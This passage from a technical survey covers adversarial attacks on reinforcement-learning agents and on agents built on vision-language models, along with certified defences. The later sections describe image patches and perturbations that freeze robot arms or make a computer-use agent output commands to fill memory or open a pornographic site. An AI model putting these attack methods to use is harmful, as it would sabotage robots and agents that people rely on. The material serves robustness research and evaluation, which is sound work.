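With λ = 1, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09 and an advantage of 10 becomes 0.91. During the attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match it. This takes a single forward pass, which lasts 1.56 milliseconds per frame in Pong.

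The table gives average Breakout scores over ten runs for attackers with full access to the victim. Skip and S-T perturb only selected frames, following the methods of Kos and Song and of Lin and colleagues. AdvRL-GAN and TSGE, like PA-AD, train the attack with reinforcement learning.

| Attack | DQN | A3C | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.8 | 384.5 | 415.6 | 426.6 |
| FGSM | 34.3 | 35.5 | 34.6 | 40.6 |
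| Skip | 31.5 | 32.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 |
| S-T | 57.7 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 44.4 |
| PA-AD | 46.4 | 53.9 | 48.0 | 65.7 |
| AdvRL-GAN | 32.4 | 9.1 | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| TSGE | 6.4 | 15.3 | 25.5 | 34.3 |
| AAT | 6.6 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

AAT is the strongest attack on three of the four agents and ties with TSGE on the DQN. PA-AD does worse than FGSM here, although it beat every myopic attack in Sun and colleagues' tests. The AAT study limits the perturbation's ℓ2 norm instead of its ℓ∞ norm, and at its budgets every attack in the table removes more than 80% of the score. Planning can show little benefit against an undefended agent when FGSM already removes most of its score.

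The study's tests on defended agents are more informative. A Pong DQN trained on adversarial examples scored 17.9 without an attack and 16.1 under FGSM, but −4.7 under PA-AD and −10.2 under AAT. AAT was the strongest attack in 8 of the 12 combinations of defence and training algorithm, and PA-AD or AdvRL-GAN was strongest in the other four.

He and colleagues attribute AAT's success to the link between successive perturbations. The adversary's equation gives a reason to doubt this, because if the victim has no memory, the best perturbation depends only on the current state, and a perfect adversary would gain nothing from remembering earlier steps. History can still help an imperfect adversary, or one that attacks an agent with memory. But AAT also differs from PA-AD in its training data and in how it generates pixels, and these differences could explain its success. He and colleagues did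 find that adding the longer windows improved the attack, which supports using history within their design.

AAT's effectiveness also depends on the recordings it learns from. With recordings in which FGSM had cut the victim's reward by more than 80%, AAT reduced a Seaquest DQN's score from 2,385 to 360. With recordings of 50% to 80% reductions, the score fell to 367. With recordings of random perturbations, the agent still scored 2,326. AAT can therefore pick out the effective parts of mediocre attacks, but in this game it didn't find an effective attack when the recordings contained none.

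In a simulated football game, FGSM and the two timing attacks often made the player with the ball lose control of it. AAT tended to make the player pass to an opponent, which gave the other team a chance to score. As with forcing the bridge, the worst consequence of AAT's attack comes several steps after the perturbed frame.

Some recent work on long-run attacks perturbs observations other than images. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained an attack to reduce long-run return. It outperformed PGD on two simulated four-legged robots, but the victims observed 34 physical quantities instead of images.

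An attacker has a stronger reason to use history against a world-model agent. Wang and colleagues argue that DreamerV3's latent state smooths out isolated pixel noise, so perturbations optimised one frame at a time have difficulty building up an effect. Their attack aims to minimise the total reward from the first perturbed frame to the end of the episode, using proxies inside the victim such as the critic's value or the world model's predicted reward. It blends each perturbation with the previous one so that the changes persist long enough to affect the latent state. The attack accounts for the agent's memory, but it doesn't solve the adversary's decision problem, because the attacker never learns from the rewards which states to lead the agent into.

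## When a failed attack does not mean a robust agent

An attack searches for a harmful perturbation, and it can miss one that exists. If a Pong agent still scores 20 under PGD, its worst-case return within the budget is at most 20, but it could be −21. The worst case is a minimum over every observation in B(s), while PGD follows only one path through that set on each frame. An attack can therefore prove that an agent is vulnerable by driving its return down, but it cannot prove that the agent is robust.

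### How a gradient attack misses

The usual attack on a DQN passes the Q-values through a softmax, which can saturate. If the preferred action's Q-value is 110 higher than the others, each other action gets a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to store. The program rounds it to zero, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes exactly zero for every pixel, and PGD never leaves its starting point. A perturbation that changes the agent's action may still exist. In their Atari experiments, Zhang and colleagues clip each reward to between −1 and 1, which keeps true Q-values within 100 of zero and makes such large gaps unlikely. They could occur in an agent trained on raw game scores. An attack on the gap between Q-values avoids the problem.

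Researchers call this gradient masking. Harmful perturbations exist, but the attacker can't find them by following the gradient. Some defences cause it by accident. Defensive distillation, which Wu and colleagues include in their survey of defences for agents, trains a network on the softened outputs of another. The trained network's top output tends to lead the others by a very large margin. This defence stopped early gradient attacks on classifiers until Carlini and Wagner got past it with a loss on the raw outputs.

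Preprocessing can also remove the gradient. If a designer rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32 grey levels before the network receives it, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But an attacker who raises a pixel from level 47 to 49 changes its rounded value from 32 to 64. The attacker can recover a usable gradient by rounding in the forward pass and ignoring the rounding in the backward pass, much as the attacks in *ARB4WM* replaced JPEG compression with a smooth approximation.

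Extra PGD steps help only if they let the search reach new perturbations. For DQN agents, Zhang and colleagues start PGD at the clean frame and typically set the step size to ε/K, where K is the number of steps. With ten steps, a pixel whose gradient is positive six times and negative four times ends 0.2ε from its clean value. With 50 steps, a pixel whose gradient is positive 30 times and negative 20 times ends at the same distance. The longer attack follows the gradient more closely, but it can't move a pixel any farther, and it may get stuck in the same place because it starts from the same point.

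An attack with a poor loss can make an agent look almost immune. One of the Walker2d agents that Zhang and colleagues trained to resist attacks earned 4912 when it wasn't attacked. Attacking it with a critic trained on its recorded behaviour, but without the penalty that keeps Robust Sarsa's critic smooth, only reduced its return to 4777. Adding the penalty reduced it to 2606. On an ordinary Humanoid agent, the attack without the penalty was stronger, reducing the return to 716, compared with 1036 with the penalty. An evaluator therefore can't tell in advance which loss will be strongest, even among close variants.

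### Checks for an evaluator

A careful evaluator gives PGD more steps without reducing the step size in proportion, and starts it from several random points. If one start has a 5% chance of finding a harmful perturbation, at least one of 20 independent starts will find one about 64% of the time. The evaluator also tries several losses, including one on the raw Q-values, and reports each agent's lowest average return across the attacks. The lowest of several noisy averages is partly luck, so the evaluator should rerun the attack that produced it on new episodes.

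Some results are signs of a failing search:

- One gradient step does more harm than many.
- Perturbations computed on another network do more harm than those computed on the victim.
- Random search finds harmful perturbations where PGD finds none.
- The damage stops growing as the budget grows, although the agent still performs well.

In the first three cases, the attacker with more steps or more access could have used the other attacker's perturbation, so its search must have missed that perturbation. In the last case, a large enough budget lets the attacker replace the frame with any other image.

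An agent's returns can make these comparisons unclear, because the attack that finds the highest loss on every frame may not reduce the return the most over an episode. Comparing attack losses on a fixed set of recorded frames avoids this problem. This test would suit Tekgul and Marchal's resistant Pong agent, which lost more points to a constant perturbation than to FGSM.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the perturbations around the defence. For example, if the defence predicts the current frame from earlier ones, as Visual Foresight does, the attacker perturbs the earlier frames so that the prediction is wrong too. Testing a defence only against attacks designed for undefended agents does not measure how well it withstands an adaptive attack.

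### Unstable gradients in image classifiers

A June 2026 paper, *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, shows how much these checks can change a conclusion. It studies image classifiers rather than agents. The network samples a label for each image, except that half the time it picks one at random to explore. It gets a reward of 1 if the label is correct, and a policy-gradient method then raises the probability of rewarded labels. The comparison networks have the same architecture but use standard supervised learning.

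The paper also tests both kinds of training combined with adversarial training, which adds images perturbed by FGSM at ε = 3/255. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that a six-layer network classifies correctly. Auto-PGD and Square Attack are part of AutoAttack, and Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients.

| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Supervised, adversarial training | Reinforcement learning, adversarial training |
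|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 88.5 | 90.1 | 87.6 |
| PGD, ℓ2, ε = 7, 250 steps | 5.0 | 55.8 | 5.0 | 48.6 |
| PGD, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255, 100 steps | 13.4 | 15.8 | 25.1 | 38.5 |
| Auto-PGD | 15.4 | 16.7 | 24.9 | 36.3 |
| Square Attack | 11.6 | 12.0 | 19.6 | 32.4 |
| Perturbations from the supervised network | 5.8 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 30.9 |
| Perturbations from the reinforcement-learning network | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.1 | 54.3 |

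Under ℓ2 PGD, reinforcement learning appears to raise accuracy from 5% to 56%, but under every other attack, the two networks without adversarial training score within about three points of each other. The transferred perturbations are the clearest evidence that PGD fails to find many harmful perturbations. The reinforcement-learning network keeps 48.8% accuracy against perturbations computed with its own gradients, but only 8.3% against those computed with the supervised network's gradients.

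This happens because the attack's steps add up on the supervised network but partly cancel on the one trained with reinforcement learning. During an attack, the cosine between successive gradients stays near 0.8 on the first network and falls to about −0.2 on the second. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* concludes that this training makes harmful regions harder to find but does not remove them.

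Two further results suggest that the ℓ2 attack was weak. Raising its budget from 0.5 to 2 lowered the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy only from 71% to 69%. A deeper network, an ordinary supervised ResNet-18, kept 46% accuracy at a budget of 7, which allows an average change of about 32 grey levels in every value. The paper attributes this accuracy to the smoother representations of deeper networks with residual connections, but a saturated loss or another failure of the search could produce the same result.

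The last column of the table is better evidence of robustness, because the advantage remains under Square Attack and transferred perturbations, which don't use the network's own gradients. But the reinforcement-learning networks trained for 2,000 passes through the data and the supervised ones for 100, which may account for some of the advantage.

The masking effect may not carry over to agents. Huang and colleagues' Atari agents were also trained by reinforcement learning, and a single gradient step of a quarter of a grey level was often enough to halve their returns.

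### Training on attacked frames

Zhang and colleagues tested whether attacking agents during training makes them robust, using Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist and Road Runner. They trained DQN agents for 6 million frames, with a single unstacked frame as input, and for some agents they perturbed half the training frames. At test time, they attacked with ten steps of untargeted PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, or one grey level, and averaged the scores over 50 episodes.

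This attack cut the average score of ordinary agents from 21 to −21 in Pong, from 34 to 0 in Freeway, and from 1,308 to 56 in Bank Heist. Agents trained on attacked frames did no better under the attack, scoring −21 in Pong, 0 in Freeway, and 9 in Bank Heist. They also played worse than ordinary agents when there was no attack, scoring only 10 in Pong.

A classifier's training images keep their labels when an attacker perturbs them, but an agent gets its feedback only by acting in its environment. Schott and colleagues point out that a strong attack can prevent an agent from ever completing its task, which removes the reward signal it needs to improve. Under a weak attack, the agent still receives that signal but learns little. No single attack strength suits every state, because a robot in an open room can recover from a perturbation that would send it off a narrow bridge.

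A small drop in return under attack means little unless the agent also scores well without one. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents that observe physical quantities instead of images. A Hopper agent attacked on half its training steps earned 174 without an attack at test time, while an ordinary one earned 3168. The corresponding Walker2d agent had never learned to walk, so its return barely fell, from −11.0 without an attack to −11.6 under the strongest one.

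Schott and colleagues instead adjust the strength of the attack to the state. Let Q_clean be the best return achievable without an attack after taking a given action, and Q_worst the best achievable under the strongest attack. An attack preserves a fraction α of the reward if the best agent trained against it can still achieve at least

Q_worst + α (Q_clean − Q_worst)

If the two values are 10 and −10 and α is 0.3, the attack must leave the agent able to get a return of −4. A larger α gives the agent more reward to learn from but less reason to prefer safe routes. The bridge from the robot example is worth 8 normally and −10 under attack, and the detour is worth 6 either way. If the attack always lowers the return to the limit, the bridge is worth −10 + 18α, so the agent should take the detour unless α exceeds 8/9.

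In deep networks, a learned critic estimates how strong the attack can be in each state. Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of α made the agent more robust across a range of attack strengths than training at a fixed or random strength did. Their HalfCheetah agent trained against one-step attacks and observed state vectors, so the result is only indirect evidence for agents that act from images and face longer attacks.

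### The SA-DQN experiment

Zhang and colleagues let the agent play on clean frames and add a penalty to the training loss. For each state s in a batch, with preferred action a*, the penalty is

max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

The inner part is the largest lead that any perturbation within the budget can give a rival action over the preferred one. The penalty stops changing once the preferred action leads by at least c, a small positive constant, under every such perturbation. This method, SA-DQN, separates learning to play from learning to resist perturbations, so the agent still receives its ordinary rewards.

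Finding the inner maximum exactly is too hard for a network of this size. One version of the method searches for it with PGD, which may underestimate it, and the other uses convex relaxation to compute an upper bound. Both versions train without the penalty for 1.5 million frames, then raise the budget gradually from zero to 1/255. An ordinary DQN took about 15 hours to train on one graphics card, the PGD version about 40, and the convex version about 50.

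| Agent and test | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on attacked frames, no attack | 10.1 | 25.4 | 1,126 | 22,944 |
| Trained on attacked frames, 10-step PGD | −21.0 | 0.0 | 9 | 14 |
| SA-DQN with PGD, no attack | 21.0 | 33.9 | 1,245 | 34,032 |
| SA-DQN with PGD, 10-step PGD | 21.0 | 23.7 | 1,006 | 20,402 |
| SA-DQN with convex bounds, no attack | 21.0 | 30.0 | 1,235 | 44,638 |
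| SA-DQN with convex bounds, 10-step PGD | 21.0 | 30.0 | 1,232 | 44,732 |
| SA-DQN with convex bounds, 50-step PGD | 21.0 | 30.0 | 1,235 | 44,678 |

The convex version lost essentially none of its score under attack in any game, although its clean Freeway score was four points below that of an ordinary DQN. The PGD version kept most of its score in Bank Heist but lost 30% in Freeway and 40% in Road Runner.

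The comparison with Fischer and colleagues' RS-DQN is less even, because RS-DQN faced only a four-step attack. Under that attack, it scored higher in Freeway than either version of SA-DQN, but scored only 18.1 points in Pong and 5,753 in Road Runner.

The fifty-step attack did no more harm than the ten-step attack, but this is weak evidence of robustness if the step size shrank in proportion, as it typically does in this attack. Both attacks also start at the clean frame and use cross-entropy against the preferred action. These limits don't matter for Pong and Freeway, because the same experiment includes a proof that no attack within the budget could have changed any of the agent's actions.

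### Proving that an action cannot change

Such a proof, or certificate, bounds the network's outputs over the whole set of permitted frames. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel, o − ε and o + ε. For a weighted sum of the pixels, the limits are

w·o − ε Σ|wᵢ| and w·o + ε Σ|wᵢ|

This formula also underlies the FGSM attack on a linear model, but here it bounds the damage a perturbation can do. If a hidden unit outputs zero for negative sums, the method replaces any negative bounds with zero. It then repeats the calculation for each layer up to the Q-values. If the preferred action's Q-value stays above every other action's throughout these bounds, no perturbation in the ball can change the agent's choice, whatever method an attacker uses to find it.

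Interval bounds can be far too wide because they are computed separately for each hidden unit, even when the units depend on the same pixels. Suppose two hidden units h₁ and h₂ both add up two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.3, and the preferred action's lead is h₁ − h₂ + 0.3. The units always cancel, so the lead is always 0.3. With ε = 0.1, each unit ranges from 0.6 to 1.0. Interval bounds combine the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives a lower limit of 0.6 − 1.0 + 0.3 = −0.1, so they fail to certify the action even though no attack can change it.

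Convex relaxation tracks how each unit depends on the pixels. In this example, the two units cancel and the bound is exactly 0.3. But the method loses accuracy at units that may switch on or off. If a unit's weighted sum ranges from −1 to 3, its true output is zero for negative sums and then rises. The relaxation allows any output between that bent line and a straight line joining its ends. At a sum of zero, it allows outputs up to 0.75, although the true output is 0. These errors accumulate over the layers. Zhang and colleagues combine the two methods, which takes a few times as much computation as running the network normally.

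They report the share of actions during play that they could certify at 1/255:

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SA-DQN with PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SA-DQN with convex bounds | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.5% |

The PGD-trained Pong agent won every point under attack, yet none of its actions has a certificate. Its bounds may be loose, because its training did nothing to keep them tight. PGD may also have missed perturbations that would change the agent's actions, or changed some actions without making it lose a point. The true worst case lies somewhere between the bound and the attack result, but this experiment doesn't show where. Convex training narrows the gap from both sides by making the network more resistant to perturbations and its outputs easier to bound tightly.

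In Road Runner, more than half of the convex agent's actions lack a certificate. The only evidence that it is robust there comes from PGD, so the weaknesses of the 50-step test matter most in this game.

### From actions to returns and larger budgets

If every action in an episode is certified, the score is certified too, because the agent plays exactly as it would have without the attack. This argument fails if even a few certificates are missing, because changing one action takes the agent to states it would not otherwise have visited, where its actions may have no certificate. Zhang and colleagues note that an evaluator would then have to play out every combination of possible actions to find the worst return. At Bank Heist's rate, an episode of 1,000 decisions has 16 without a certificate. With two possible actions at each, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 versions of the episode to play, not counting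 those added by any new uncertified states along the way.

A certification rate of 100% covers only the episodes that the evaluator ran. A different random start can lead to frames on which the proof fails. Interpreting the rate also requires the clean score, because an agent that ignores the screen and always moves up would have every action certified.

A certificate at one budget does not extend to a larger one. Suppose the preferred action leads by 0.1 and the absolute values of the entries in that lead's gradient add up to 10. If the network is linear, a budget of 1/255 lowers the lead by at most 0.039, so the action is safe. At 3/255, the lead can fall by 0.118, which is enough to change the action. The certificate at 1/255 would be the same whether the agent failed at 2/255 or at 20/255. Failure can also come with little warning. Tekgul and Marchal's resistant Pong agent collapsed suddenly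 at a budget well above the one used in its training.

For continuous actions, a certificate can only bound how far a perturbation moves the action. Zhang and colleagues computed such bounds for simulated robots, but bounding the return would also require bounds on the physics and the rewards.

### Later defences and the attacks they faced

RADIAL builds interval bounds into the training loss differently, by penalising overlap between the range of possible Q-values for the preferred action and the ranges for the other actions. Its Atari tests relied mainly on PGD, so they don't show how the agent would do outside the certified region against an attack planned over an episode.

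WocaR addresses that kind of attack more directly. It uses bounds to list the actions an attacker could force in each state, then learns the return the agent would get if the attacker always forced the worst one. It trains the policy to raise that return. The agent can therefore learn to avoid the bridge, whereas an agent trained only to keep its actions unchanged treats all changes alike. WocaR's Atari tests included both PGD and PA-AD, the planned attack with a director and an actor.

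Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the layers. The agent runs its network on many copies of a frame with added Gaussian noise and takes the most common action. If that action has a probability p above one half under noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can displace it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.23. That falls short of the budget in the SA-DQN experiment, because changing all 7,056 values of a frame by one grey level has an ℓ2 norm of 0.33. More noise would extend the radius, but σ = 0.1 already amounts to about 25 grey levels, and the agent has to play well through it. The agent must also estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

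High scores in 2025 and 2026 still depend heavily on which attack is used. In Freeway, the diffusion-based defence DP-DQN withstood PGD and PA-AD but not SHIFT. The adversarially trained Pong agent in the AAT tests withstood FGSM but not PA-AD or AAT.

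## Attacks on robots and web agents built on vision-language models

The attacked agents described so far each learned from rewards to play one game or control one simulated body. Many newer agents start from a vision-language model, a large network that takes images and text as input and generates text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) adapts such a network to output a robot's next movement, given a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the carrot". A web agent uses a vision-language model to choose clicks and keystrokes from screenshots.

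A white-box attacker still holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the pixels. But the input now includes the user's instruction, which the attacker usually can't know in advance, so one image has to work for many instructions.

### Losses over tokens and features

A vision-language model generates its output one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or another symbol from a fixed vocabulary, and at each position the model computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary. Many VLAs also represent movements as tokens. OpenVLA, an open robot model used in most of the robot studies below, encodes each movement as a short sequence of tokens for the arm's change of position, its rotation and its gripper.

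To make the model generate a chosen output y₁, …, yₘ, the attacker lowers

L = −Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | image, instruction, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

This is the cross-entropy of a targeted attack, summed over the tokens. The probability of the whole output is the product of the token probabilities, so long targets are harder to produce. If each of 52 tokens has a probability of 0.99, a model that always picks the most probable token produces the complete target every time, but one that samples its output does so 0.99⁵² = 59% of the time.

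An attacker can also differentiate a feature loss, which is computed from the model's internal features. The model's first stage, the vision encoder, divides the image into a grid of square tiles and converts each tile into a list of numbers, its features. The rest of the model receives no other information about the image, so distorting the features enough disrupts the later stages. A feature loss needs only the encoder's weights and takes less computation than differentiating through the whole model, but it gives the attacker little control over what the agent does instead.

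An attacker who doesn't know which instruction the agent will receive can add up the loss over a sample of plausible ones. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the target's log-probability at a rate of 0.5 under the first instruction, but lowers it at rates of 0.2 and 0.4 under two others. An attacker who considers only the first instruction brightens the pixel, but the three rates add up to −0.1, so an attacker who considers all three darkens it.

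### Making a robot stop

A robot that stops at the wrong moment can also cause harm, for example during surgery or on a production line. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) computed images that make a robot do nothing regardless of its instruction. The attack targets a single token, which for OpenVLA is a special "do nothing" token. SpatialVLA and π₀, two other open robot models, generate several movements at once, and for them the target is the token that ends the sequence.

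Stopping the robot also makes the attack easier to sustain, because each camera image is almost the same as the last while the arm stays still. When the arm moves, the view often changes, and a perturbation computed for the old view may no longer work.

The attacker in *FreezeVLA* has the model's weights and optimises one image against 20 instructions. Before each change to the image, a second search makes the instructions harder to defeat. It uses gradients to find the most influential word in each instruction, replaces it with a synonym, and keeps the synonym if the stop token becomes less probable. The two searches work against each other:

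min over δ of max over synonyms of Σₚ −log P(stop | o + δ, p)

Here p ranges over the 20 instructions. The ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, or four grey levels, and PGD takes 100 steps of one level each.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested the images on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. Each test gave the robot the task's original instruction, which the attacker had not used. The table gives the percentage of images that made the robot stop, averaged over four groups of tasks.

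| Attack | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| PGD, one instruction | 20.1 | 17.0 | 2.5 |
| PGD, 20 randomly chosen instructions | 49.0 | 92.0 | 25.4 |
| PGD, 20 instructions written by a language model | 70.1 | 93.4 | 49.1 |
| FreezeVLA, 20 randomly chosen instructions | 65.1 | 93.2 | 54.2 |
| FreezeVLA, 20 instructions written by a language model | 73.3 | 95.4 | 59.8 |

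Most of the improvement over plain PGD comes from using many instructions. With instructions written by a language model, the synonym search raises the attack's success rate by only 3.2 points on SpatialVLA, 2.0 on OpenVLA and 10.7 on π₀. With randomly chosen instructions, it adds more on SpatialVLA (16.1 points) and π₀ (28.8), probably because a random sample covers less of what a user might ask. It adds only 1.2 points on OpenVLA, where the attack already succeeds 92.0% of the time without it. On SpatialVLA, the success rate rises with the number of instructions and begins to level off at about ten.

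The synonym search can turn sensible instructions into nonsense. In one run, "put the bowl on the scale" became "put the bowl on the weighing machine" and later "put the bowl on the see cable car". No user would type the last version, but optimizing the image to work even with that instruction makes it work over a wider range of inputs.

The attack on SpatialVLA almost never worked when perturbations were limited to one grey level, but it succeeded on more than 95% of images when the limit was eight. These rates are per image rather than per episode, so they don't directly measure how long a robot would stay still.

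### Perturbing only the tiles that matter

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ADVLA*, attacked OpenVLA through its vision encoder alone. For each camera image, their attack raises

1 − cos(F(o + δ), F(o))

where F(o) is the encoder's output after conversion to the format the language model accepts, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two outputs. Like the action-difference losses, this one has no gradient at the clean image, so the attack needs a random start.

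In one version, the attacker changes only the tiles with the highest attention weights in the encoder. These weights determine how much each tile contributes to the result. The attacker keeps the gradient for the top 10% of the 256 tiles, about 26, and sets it to zero everywhere else. The attention is mainly on the robot arm.

The table gives the percentage of LIBERO tasks that OpenVLA failed, averaged over 2,000 attempts. Without an attack, it failed 23.5%. The number of gradient steps equals the budget in grey levels.

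| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 24.3 | 25.2 | 23.9 |
| ADVLA, all tiles | 39.2 | 90.7 | 100.0 |
| ADVLA, gradient weighted by attention | 47.4 | 92.4 | 100.0 |
| ADVLA, top 10% of tiles | 39.1 | 91.4 | 100.0 |

Restricting the gradient steps to a tenth of the tiles did not weaken the attack. But the published algorithm adds its initial noise to the whole image, so pixels outside those tiles may also change.

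The eight-point gain from attention weighting at 2/255 is odd, because positive weights don't change the sign of any gradient entry and therefore don't change the steps. The gain suggests that the code differs from the published formulas.

With six steps at a stated budget of 4/255, the failure rate reached 100%. Here, too, the attack may have exceeded its budget, because the formulas limit the size of each step instead of the total change. If the code does the same, six steps of one grey level could move a pixel by six levels, while the budget allows four.

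Each step takes about 0.06 seconds on a fast graphics card, so six steps take about 0.36 seconds per image. That is too slow for a robot that makes more than about three decisions a second, but the simulator can pause while the attack runs. An earlier attack, UADA, takes about 15 hours to compute a single reusable patch for one group of tasks.

### Stickers in the camera's view

FreezeVLA and ADVLA write their perturbations directly into the pixel array. To do this to a real robot, an attacker would need access to the camera's data. Someone who can only place objects in the room can't change every pixel by four grey levels, and ordinary variations in lighting are easily larger than that. But they can put up a printed sticker. Sticker attacks limit which part of the image changes instead of how much each pixel changes.

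If p is a mask that equals 1 inside the sticker and 0 elsewhere, the robot receives

(1 − p) ⊙ o + p ⊙ δ

where ⊙ multiplies the arrays entry by entry. The sticker δ replaces the pixels under it and can contain any colours.

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a 50 by 50 pixel patch in a 224 by 224 image, or 5% of the area. A patch this size can still change the image far more, measured by ℓ2 norm, than a small ℓ∞ budget allows. Turning every colour pixel in the patch from black to white produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of 86.6, while changing every value in the full image by 4/255 produces a norm of 6.1.

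Their attack, EDPA, needs the weights of the image and text encoders but not those of the language model behind them. It raises two feature losses. One grows as each tile's features become harder to match to the same tile's features in the clean image. The other is the average over all tiles i and instruction tokens j of

|cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, wⱼ)|

where pᵢ and p′ᵢ are a tile's features before and after the patch is added, and wⱼ are the features of a token. This measures how much the patch disturbs the link between picture and instruction. The table shows average failure rates on LIBERO, in per cent.

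| Victim | No patch | Patch of random noise | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 |
| π₀ | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 |

OpenVLA-OFT and π₀ also use a camera on the robot's wrist. Xu and colleagues gave each camera its own patch. This is easy in a simulator but doesn't correspond to one sticker seen from two angles. They suggest that a second viewpoint makes these models more robust, but the models differ in other ways too.

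The finished patches resemble robot arms. Xu and colleagues think the vision encoders have adapted too closely to robot arms, which appear in nearly all of their training images. The attention maps in *ADVLA* also concentrate on the arm, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

EDPA's patches are colourful and conspicuous. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to make the patch look ordinary. Their attack, DURA, adds some noise to a compressed version of a normal picture, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. Each step also changes the picture to make the robot more likely to take a chosen action. The diffusion model plays the same role as in SHIFT, but SHIFT generated whole false frames for game-playing agents, while DURA generates only the patch.

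DURA made OpenVLA fail every LIBERO task when it had access to the model's weights. Without that access, it estimated the gradient from the robot's responses to 204,800 queries and caused failure 86.0% of the time. An ordinary picture in the same place caused failure 39.5% of the time. The competing black-box attack reached 42.3%, so its optimisation added only 2.8 percentage points.

The column of results labelled "physical" also comes from simulation. Han, Yao and colleagues computed these patches on a version of OpenVLA trained with recordings of real robots, then tested them on LIBERO, where the black-box failure rate was 79.3%.

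They also tested printed patches on a real Franka arm. A fixed camera filmed the arm, which had to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when they placed the patch in view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. They also report making the arm move forward when it should not have. A patch can therefore keep its effect despite changes from printing, lighting and perspective. However, the demonstration covers only one task, and the main results include no success rate for the real arm. An ordinary sticker would have been a useful control, since an ordinary picture caused extra failures in simulation.

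### Between a web page and the model

A browser reproduces an image much more faithfully than a printer and camera do, so small perturbations have a better chance of surviving. But a web attacker seldom controls the whole screenshot. A seller on a shopping site controls a product photo, and the site and the user's computer determine everything around it. Several steps lie between that photo and the model:

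1. The browser draws the page, and the computer adjusts the colours for the monitor.
2. The agent takes a screenshot, which holds only whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255.
3. In many agents, a screen parser finds buttons, links and pictures, gives each a label, and lists them in text.
4. The agent resizes the screenshot to fit the model.
5. The model generates a response, and another program extracts a command from it and ignores the rest.

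Rounding pixel values to whole levels erases very faint perturbations, as it does in saved Atari frames. If the attacker rounds after every gradient step, it also erases any step smaller than half a level. Resizing is mostly weighted averaging, which is differentiable, but common image libraries don't compute the derivative, so attackers substitute a version that does.

The parser is harder to include in the gradient calculation because its output is a set of discrete boxes and labels. A small change in the image may leave them unchanged, or it may add or remove a box.

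### A patch on the screen

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, attacked agents that operate a Windows computer. MIP stands for malicious image patch, a region covering about a seventh of the screenshot. The patch is part of the desktop background in one setting and the picture in a social media post in the other.

They avoided differentiating the parser by placing the patch where the parser draws no boxes, then checking that the perturbation didn't create any. They rounded the pixel values after every step. They never had to use their safeguard for an unwanted box, probably because the perturbation was too small to affect the parser.

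The attacked agent is built on the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model. The attack is designed to make it generate one of two commands, a 33-token command that fills the computer's memory or a 52-token command that opens a pornographic website. The optimisation stops once every token of the target command has a probability above 99%. An attempt counts as a success only if the agent generates the command word for word, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

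The table shows success rates in per cent, with ranges over the two settings and two commands. The last row covers only the social media setting.

| Patch computed for | Tested on | Most probable token | Sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request and screen | The same request and screen | 100 | 100 |
| One request and screen | New requests | 57–100 | 31–66 |
| One request and screen | New screens | 0 | 0 |
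| 12 requests and 12 screens | New requests and screens | 100 | 75–90 |
| 12 requests and 12 screens | New requests, screens and parser | 40–98 | 24–71 |
| 12 requests and 12 screens | New screens, after the agent had navigated to the site | 42–67 | 38–45 |

The simple version of the attack often still worked when the user's request changed, but it failed on a new screen. In the desktop setting, the request is only a small part of the roughly 4,000 tokens of text that the model receives. Moving the icons changes both the picture and the parser's long description of it, which probably alters the model's input more than a new request does.

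Optimising over many screens solved this problem, but in the desktop setting it took 20,000 steps instead of 600. The new screens were also limited, since icons never covered the patch and the attacker's post always came first in the feed. The tests therefore didn't show whether the patch works further down the page.

### A page under the attacker's control

*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), also known as WebInject, gives the attacker more power. The attacker owns or has broken into a website and can perturb the whole visible page by changing its source code. But the attacker can't edit the screenshot itself, because the user's own computer takes it.

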